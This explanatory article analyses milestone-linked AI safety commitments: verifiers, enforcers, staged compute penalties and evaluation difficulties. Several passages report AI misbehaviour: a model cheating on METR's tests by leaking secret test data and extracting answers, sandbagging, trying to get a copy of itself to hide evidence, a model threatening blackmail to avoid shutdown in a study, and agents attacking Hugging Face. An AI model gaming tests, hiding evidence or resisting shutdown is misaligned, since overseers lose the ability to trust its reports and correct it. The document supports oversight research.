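# Conditional and performance-linked commitments in AI safety regimes

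## What a milestone-linked commitment is

A milestone-linked commitment is a promise or rule that requires a party to reach a measurable result by a certain date, or before it takes a further step, and sets a consequence if it does not. In AI safety the party is usually a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some proposals would also bind countries. The result is often protective work, such as developing a test that can detect a dangerous ability in a model or a defence against theft of the model. Most such commitments are still voluntary promises or proposals.

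Many of the proposed consequences act on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes three uses of compute: running models for paying customers, research to build stronger models, and research to make models safer. All three use the same chips, so a rule can slow the development of stronger models by shifting compute to the other two uses, without closing the company's business.

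### The five parts

The obligation is what the party undertakes to do. The milestone is the measurable result that shows whether the party has done it, together with the date or event by which the result is due. The verifier is the body that decides whether the party met the milestone. The consequence schedule lists what follows a first, second and later miss, with the size and date of each consequence. The enforcer is the body that can impose those consequences.

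A simple promise by Magic, a developer of coding models, contains all five in some form. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes the promise. Magic tracks its models' scores on chosen benchmarks. If the scores pass a set level before Magic has built adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it will halt further model development until the tests are ready. The table compares this promise with a staged version that includes a cure period, which is the time a party has to fix a miss before the consequence applies.

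| Part | Magic's promise | A staged version, with invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Build adequate tests for dangerous capabilities | The same |
| Milestone | Tests ready before the model passes set benchmark scores | The same |
| Verifier | Magic itself, on the wording of the clause | An outside auditor |
| Consequence schedule | Development halts until the tests are ready | A cure period of 30 days; then a loss of 10 percent of development compute; after 90 days, a loss of half; after 180 days, a halt |
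| Enforcer | Magic itself | A regulator, or a cloud provider under contract |

Much depends on the word "adequate", because Magic would have to judge its own tests at the moment when a negative answer would stop its work. An outside auditor only partly removes that conflict, because it may have no power to act if it finds that the commitment wasn't met. A cloud provider can withhold compute, but it has little basis for judging whether a safety test is any good. Verification and enforcement are therefore worth treating as separate roles, even where one body does both.

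The part most often missing from existing AI commitments is the enforcer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strain in AI governance, found that no body can impose consequences on developers that perform poorly on their voluntary commitments. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers fill this gap by making money, insurance and compute conditional on outside supervision. The paper concedes that this arrangement would bind only willing companies, and that durable oversight of the most powerful systems would need legislation.

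### Where the idea came from

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies signed a common set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would treat as intolerable and what it would do about them. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. The text of the commitments, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also requires thresholds whose breach can be assessed, but it contains no penalty and no outside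 enforcer.

Later that year Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, wrote a primer for the Carnegie Endowment on if-then commitments, a term he credits to an earlier paper. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard if a model shows a stated capability, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguard is not ready. Part of the appeal is political, because people can support such a promise without first agreeing on whether or when a dangerous capability will arrive. Those who think it is close can expect real protection soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect little burden beyond some testing.

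Karnofsky's worked example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. It runs as follows:

- The "if" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.
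- The "then" has two requirements. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.
- If the developer cannot meet these requirements, it should neither deploy nor even store the model until it can. In practice this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the capability is near.

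The primer explains in detail how to tell whether a model has the capability. The ideal test would be an experiment comparing novices who have the model's help with a control group who do not. Since nobody can run that experiment with real weapons, developers use safer and easier substitutes, and they can leave a margin by acting when a model comes close to having the capability. To test the safeguards, a team can try to extract the forbidden advice from the model and approve the protections only if the team fails to get it.

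The Carnegie Endowment primer offers much less on enforcement. Karnofsky points to company boards and outside audits in the short run and to regulation in the long run. In the example, the only consequence of a miss is that the developer must wait, whether the safeguards are a week or a year late and whether it is the developer's first miss or its third. The example does not specify what happens to a developer that deploys the model anyway. The limited treatment of enforcement was partly a deliberate division of labour. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) covers the choice of capabilities in more depth and explicitly sets enforcement aside.

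Karnofsky expected formal standards and outside audits to gain importance within one to two years, with regulation possible after about two. Events have only partly followed that order. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the *International AI Safety Report* in February that there were still no standardised external audits of company frameworks. By then California had already passed Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes that pledge as voluntary and reports an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

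Rules that would limit or redirect compute remain proposals. The best-developed set is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It has four options, which Gan summarises as a temporary pause on improving frontier models; minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research (compute floors); a delay before developers may use their newest models for AI research; and a cap on the estimated chance of catastrophe per month (a risk ceiling). In November, Anthropic's chief executive added principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include a speed limit on development, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

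### Two kinds of condition

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers a duty when a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At the more severe "Critical" threshold, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. Crossing either threshold means that the model needs more protection, not that the developer has failed.

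A safety milestone, by contrast, concerns the protective work itself, and a developer misses it when that work is late or inadequate. Magic's promise about its tests is one example. Elon Musk's company xAI uses numerical thresholds. According to METR, xAI's criteria for releasing a system include an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. These thresholds are easy to check but not necessarily strict, since a model could be dishonest in nearly half of the MASK test cases and still meet the second one.

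A developer can avoid the duty attached to a capability threshold by failing to find the capability, so it has a reason to test lightly. METR warns that evaluations can significantly underestimate a model's abilities unless testers make a dedicated effort to draw them out fully. With a safety milestone, the developer has a reason to declare unfinished work finished. A verifier therefore has to look for missed capabilities when checking a threshold and for weak safeguards when checking a milestone.

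In an if-then commitment, the capability threshold acts as a deadline for the safety milestone, since the safeguards must be ready by the time the capability appears. The deadline has no fixed date, and a developer that builds stronger models faster reaches it sooner. A risk ceiling goes further and merges both conditions into a single number, because the estimated danger rises with capability and falls with protective work. In Gan's scenario, the danger from the final model without protection is about 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurement, so they are less a prediction than an illustration of how a limit on danger can require a certain amount of safety work to be finished by a certain point.

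### Two kinds of step-down

A step-down is a stage at which a party's resources or permissions shrink, or its obligations loosen. Company policies already include both kinds, which have very different effects.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, set out a short schedule of increasingly severe consequences that applied if a model needed a stronger set of protections, known as ASL-3, that Anthropic could not put in place immediately. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model with comparable or greater capabilities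 until the security protections were in place. The schedule did not specify sizes or dates of the kind a regulator would need, and Anthropic would have imposed every step on itself.

G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, sets a different consequence for each type of failure. If it cannot achieve the necessary deployment protections, it restricts the model's release. If it cannot achieve the necessary security, it pauses further development of the model's capabilities.

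A release clause frees a party from some of its duties when rivals do not accept or keep similar ones. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends that early voluntary commitments contain such "escape clauses" and reproduces wording from METR. Under that wording, a developer could continue despite the danger if it had strong reason to think that others were moving ahead with comparably dangerous models and had exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would also have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe.

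Anthropic's newer policy has a looser clause. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in company safety frameworks, quotes the company's promise to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This condition depends on the company's own belief about its lead, which outsiders would find hard to check.

Losing compute or permissions penalizes the developer that missed the milestone. A release clause mainly protects developers that kept their commitments from falling behind a rival that did not. It may also discourage the rival from defecting, if the rival values the other developers' restraint. But a single defection, or even a mistaken belief that one has occurred, could release everybody.

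### Why use stages, and the main worry

A single severe penalty for any miss, with no stages, is difficult to use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by the governance researcher Schuett that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives for superficial compliance. A developer that has signed a contract may also try to get out of it. *Who Can Say No?* points out that a laboratory facing a stop to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. A verifier that knows this may hesitate to find a miss.

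Smaller steps also help when the evidence is doubtful, because a verifier can justify a modest, reversible cut more easily than a shutdown. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Stages also keep pressure on a developer after it misses a milestone. Once it has paid a single fixed fine, it loses nothing more by remaining late, but under a schedule it faces further losses until it finishes the work.

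Going through the stages takes time, however, and there may not be enough if a model is already dangerous. A sensible schedule would need a way to skip straight to a halt.

The main worry is that a developer in a race will put up with the early stages rather than slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Karnofsky likewise did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

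Growing compute makes the problem worse. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, permanently losing a tenth of it sets the developer back by only about a month. If the safety work would have delayed its next model by three months, missing the milestone is faster, at least until the next stage arrives. Later stages can change that only if they are large enough and the developer believes they will happen. A developer that expects to be far ahead by then may not worry much about them.

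## Setting a milestone and deciding that it was missed

A consequence schedule can't start until someone finds that a party missed its milestone. A developer that stands to lose compute will probably contest that finding, and a vague milestone makes it easier to contest. Drafters can choose among four kinds of milestone: a step completed by a date, an amount spent on safety, a result on a test, or an estimated level of risk. The easiest to check generally reveal the least about how dangerous a model is.

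### Four kinds of milestone

A process date is a deadline for an organisational step, such as hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year. A verifier can read the contract to check whether the developer met the deadline. A missed process date also gives early warning, because a developer can take the step long before it has a dangerous model, and a developer that doesn't is probably unprepared for harder duties.

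The usual way to game a process date is to take a weaker version of the promised step. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of the pledge. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI would have met a milestone that required only signed agreements by the end of November but, on Mowshowitz's account, would have missed one that specified employee-level access.

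An input milestone measures what a developer puts into safety work, usually as a share of its compute. It also gives early warning, because a shortfall in resources appears before a shortfall in research. However, it is hard to decide what counts as safety work. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, claimed that the company had not kept its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed the promise in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. An outsider could settle such a dispute only with the company's compute records and an agreed definition of safety work. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests might qualify, although the company needs much of that work to sell the model anyway. A developer can therefore reach the target by relabelling what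 it already does. Even if it reaches the target honestly, the work may produce nothing useful.

Most company policies rely on test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains why in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Training compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less of it, so it works best as a first filter. Regulators care about risk itself, but it is hard to estimate. Capability tests are a compromise between the two. They give a later warning than a process date or a spending target, because testers need a trained model, which the company may already be using internally. A developer can also game a test by training on similar questions or by choosing conditions that suit its model.

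Milestones based on estimated risk, such as a risk ceiling, have a precedent in aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, AI has no comparable record, and its failures may take entirely new forms. A risk estimate could give the earliest warning, because forecasters can make one before training begins, but it rests on assumptions that a developer can adjust until the estimate falls below the ceiling.

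The evidence behind such an estimate can be weak even when no one intends to game the result. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered the danger from AI that automates AI research, and drew partly on a survey about how people used the company's models. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, given its sample size, coarse questions and framing. They also cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

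### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely discussed test of general capability is the 50 percent time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone.

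To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times skilled professionals on a set of more than 100 coding tasks, which take humans anywhere from a few minutes to a full day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length assigned to a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the effect of a few very slow ones. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR uses its successes and failures to calculate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent.

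The human times involve some judgment. METR's professionals had less context for each task than someone who does the same work daily, so the times are probably longer than an expert would need. Top engineers at AI companies would also be faster. But METR left out failed attempts, and the task lengths would have gone up if it had counted a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that different conventions for human times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, enough to move a model from 14 hours to 17.5.

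### Three results for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software setup.

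Suppose that a rule required a developer to finish certain security measures before its model's time horizon passed 16 hours. The figure is invented, and no AI law or company policy described here contains such a trigger. If the security work was unfinished, METR's three calculations would have led to these verdicts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Verdict at 16 hours |
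|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No miss |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Miss |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is far outside the range that the tasks measure reliably | Miss |

Choosing a scoring method in advance would not have fully solved the problem, because a workable rule must also state who bears the burden of proof. The intervals that METR gave under the two methods both include the 16-hour line. If the rule applied only when testers were confident that the model had passed the line, neither method would show a miss, since the intervals start at 5 and 13 hours. If the developer instead had to show with confidence that its model was still below the line, both methods would show a miss, since both intervals extend above 16 hours.

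METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. It also concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That seems a sensible way to reach an expert opinion, but it would be an awkward basis for a penalty, because part of the evidence came from the company under review and another expert could weigh the evidence differently. A rule could reduce the problem by specifying in advance a second test to use if the main one does not give a reliable result.

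The standard scoring method can also delay a duty that a high score triggers, because METR counts cheating as failure and a model that cheats more therefore gets a lower horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the invented rule, the cheating would have given the developer more time to finish its security work, even though a model that breaks rules to succeed needs more protection. The prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so testers need to set both before the test begins.

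### Deliberate underperformance and clean results

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to score higher, but a capability threshold also creates the opposite problem, deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can hold a model back by giving it few attempts or poor tools. The developer can also submit a version trained to refuse dangerous questions, which will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. For its evaluation, METR received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, as well as the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

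A model could also underperform without being instructed to if it recognised that it was being tested. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so, but observed that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. Deliberate failure is harder to detect than cheating because it looks like ordinary inability, so a low score is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high one.

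Good behaviour is difficult to interpret for a similar reason. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

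A milestone that required fewer detected incidents each quarter could therefore do harm. The quickest way to meet it might be to train the model until its written reasoning no longer showed anything suspicious, a practice METR praised OpenAI for avoiding. A milestone for the monitoring system itself would be safer. Testers could stage known kinds of misbehaviour and measure how many the system catches. Similar exercises already take place voluntarily. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported in October 2026 that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

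Tests for scheming (a model secretly working against its developer's wishes) have drawn criticism from the opposite direction. In a July 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many of them rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes one of the best-known cases, in which an Anthropic model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and closed off the model's other options one by one. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the shocking demonstration as a way to teach people about the risks. That is a fair use of the method, but the result cannot establish how often a model would resort to blackmail in normal use, so it would be a poor basis for a milestone expressed as a rate.

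Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that test results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a system, and then to several systems working together.

### From company records to a finding

Nearly all the evidence about a milestone comes from the developer. Outsiders see some of it in periodic reports, which Anthropic published in February and August 2026. METR published its review of the February report's section on automated research on 8 May, and its review of the same section in the August report on 5 November. If reviews of a binding milestone took as long, a finding would arrive about three months after the report, when the developer might already be running a stronger model.

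Reviewers can also change the document they are reviewing. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one that it received on 3 March. The exchange worked somewhat like a cure period, although no consequence depended on it. A binding schedule would have to specify whether the verifier judges the first version or the corrected one.

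Reports about released products leave out the models that a company uses only internally. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. In early 2026 it ran a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR wrote that they had no editorial control over its public report.

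Incidents are a second source of evidence, but much depends on how they are defined. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law under which companies would report "critical safety incidents involving deployed models". A month later, its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved was unreleased, so a narrow reading of the proposed duty might not have covered the whole event. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, expects long disputes over such terms. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

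Punishing companies for the number of incidents they report can also discourage them from looking. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as only one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had itself reported the incidents in that count to the attorney general's office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A milestone could reduce the disincentive to look for incidents by requiring prompt and complete reports and penalizing companies more for concealing an incident than for having one.

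Employees can disclose what an official report leaves out, if they feel able to speak. Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easier parts of OpenAI's proposal to put into law, because Congress can copy existing statutes. But the proposal protects reports of "severe risks" without defining the term, which would make a retaliation case hard to win.

A dispute arose at OpenAI in October 2026 after the company fired three employees for what it described as violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees need a written rule on what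 they may tell a verifier. Also in October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Someone has to formally decide that a milestone was missed. Under current voluntary arrangements, an evaluator can publish a critical conclusion, but this has no automatic consequences. OpenAI's proposed law would require a yearly audit of whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, and a government evaluation that ends in recommendations. The proposal calls for enforceable consequences in general terms but doesn't specify who would make a formal finding or what would follow from one. Khan calls this the least developed part of the proposal and the part that gives force to the rest. The proposal also gives no one the role of ruling on disputed redactions. Khan suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted version of each report with a regulator.

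### Who should do the checking

When Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR in October 2026, it listed four conditions for an outside evaluator of frontier models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), these are the expertise to judge a model and to notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The list does not include the authority to declare that a milestone was missed. None of the four verifiers below clearly meets all the conditions, and only one of them, the developer, can stop a release.

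| Verifier | Access | Who pays | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Complete | The developer | The developer |
| A paid auditor, such as Accenture at Anthropic | Set by contract; details still unsettled in October 2026 | The developer | Still unsettled in October 2026 |
| An embedded nonprofit, such as METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | The nonprofit's own funders, though developers supply model access | The evaluator, subject to narrow redactions |
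| A government tester, under OpenAI's proposed law | A mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before release | Taxpayers | The developer would have to publish the findings and its response |

Self-reporting is cheap, but the reporting party has a conflict of interest. The other three verifiers still depend on self-reporting to some extent, because outsiders cannot ask for records they don't know exist.

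Paying an outside firm reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it, because a firm that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be lenient. Khan describes the standard remedies as rotating auditors and having someone other than the audited company choose them. Both require a pool of qualified firms, and few exist yet. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

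METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it depends on the cooperation of the companies it assesses. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies give it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

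The later arrangement at Anthropic is stronger. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have much less freedom and need the company's approval to publish.

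These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator might later work with a rival. But details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

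OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a verifier would most need to check.

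Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt for access, but a bank examiner represents a public authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic because the company agreed to let it in.

A government tester would come closer to that model. OpenAI already works voluntarily with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the federal government. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre's experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they combined the flaws with another technique to produce an attack that worked about half the time.

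Khan thinks that direct government testing might be quicker to set up than a new industry of certified auditors, and easier to keep independent, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. The government also holds classified information that helps in judging threats. Its main shortage would be staff, since CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for experts on a budget of roughly $100 million a year, the figure implied by a draft House bill. Many recruits would come from those companies and might return to them, so CAISI would need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

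### When the verifier runs late

A rule has to specify what happens when a verifier misses its own deadline, as one short of staff sometimes will. OpenAI's June proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation, within a period set by law, before public release. If CAISI did not finish in time because of limited staff, hardware or other constraints, the developer could release the model without penalty.

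In a critique published later that month, Khan argued that this default was one of the proposal's central weaknesses, because the requirement would be weakest when the centre was most overloaded, such as when several companies finished models at once. Khan proposed either matching the centre's funding to its workload or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Even if the centre finished on time and found a serious danger, however, it could not block the release. The developer would only have to publish the findings and its response, and might face liability if harm followed.

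One argument for OpenAI's position is that if releases had to wait for evaluations to finish, an understaffed or overcautious agency could hold up a company indefinitely without ever finding fault with its model. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its product is a legitimate aim. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, instead favours a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Neither proposal has become law.

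Each default also affects behaviour during the evaluation. With automatic permission, a developer benefits from answering questions slowly, and testers might run out of time before they discover that two apparently harmless flaws combine into a working attack. An automatic hold gives the developer a reason to cooperate but puts less pressure on the agency to decide. A compromise could give the verifier 60 days from the moment it has full access, plus one 30-day extension if the verifier itself causes a delay. After that, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers. Any time during which the developer withheld records would not count. These periods are illustrative, but under this arrangement whoever causes a delay bears its consequences.

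### The chance of a false miss

Even a punctual and independent verifier will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a developer meets its milestone every year, but each yearly review has a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a miss. If the errors are independent, the chance that all reviews over four years are correct is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which leaves about a 34 percent chance of at least one false miss.

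The chance that reviewers wrongly find at least one miss rises quickly with the number of developers, reaching 88 percent for five compliant companies checked over the same four years. Under a release clause, one such error could free the other four companies from their commitments.

To keep the four-year risk for a single developer at 10 percent, each review would need an error rate of about 2.6 percent. It may be easier to confirm every apparent miss with a second, independent test. If each test has a 10 percent error rate, the chance of a false miss falls to 1 percent per review and to about 4 percent over four years. But real misses become harder to establish. If one test detects a real miss 80 percent of the time, two tests will both detect it only 64 percent of the time.

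These figures all assume that errors are independent, but they may well not be. The disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol came mainly from the scoring method, and repeating the test with the same method could easily reproduce the mistake. In the extreme case, where a flawed method affects the same developer every year, the chance of at least one false miss over four years stays at 10 percent, but the affected developer fails all four reviews and goes through every stage of the schedule. With independent errors, the chance of four false misses in a row would be only 1 in 10,000. A verifier should therefore confirm the miss with a different method, and preferably with different reviewers, before imposing a more severe stage.

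## How the consequences are staged and how large they must be

A consequence schedule works only if a developer would lose more by missing a milestone than it gains by skipping the safety work. AI governance offers almost no experience with setting consequences that large. Some laws in force provide for fines, but company policies promise steps without specifying how large they would be, and schedules that would cut a developer's compute have only been proposed. Most of what researchers know about penalty size comes from the economics of crime, and most of what they know about staging comes from studies of inspectors, farmers and fishers.

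### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker worked out the basic rule about size in an article first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to a milestone, this reasoning gives the condition:

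p × L ≥ G

A developer that cares only about money does better on average by missing a milestone if pL < G, where p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the miss, L is the loss the developer then suffers, and G is what it gains by missing.

The gain, G, is mostly time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against rivals that put speed first. The value of that time depends on the competition. Suppose a few months' lead would raise a developer's chance of winning a $200 billion market by two percentage points. G would then be $4 billion, even if the safety work itself cost little.

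The probability p is the chance that a verifier finds the miss and an enforcer acts on it. If verifiers find 70 percent of misses and enforcers act on 70 percent of those, p is 49 percent. This probability may also depend on the size of the offence. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs, and assumes that detection becomes more likely the more a competitor copies. Its main theorem is that, under this assumption, some finite penalty deters copying completely. A finite penalty can still be more than a company can pay.

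The loss L includes everything the developer gives up, such as fines, compute, permissions and customers. Simply multiplying it by p assumes that the developer is neutral toward risk. Becker's more general version uses utility instead of money. An offender who would earn Y from an offence, and for whom the punishment is equivalent to losing f, has an expected utility of:

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

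If an offender enjoys risk, raising the probability of conviction deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. The reverse is true for an offender who dislikes risk. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect.

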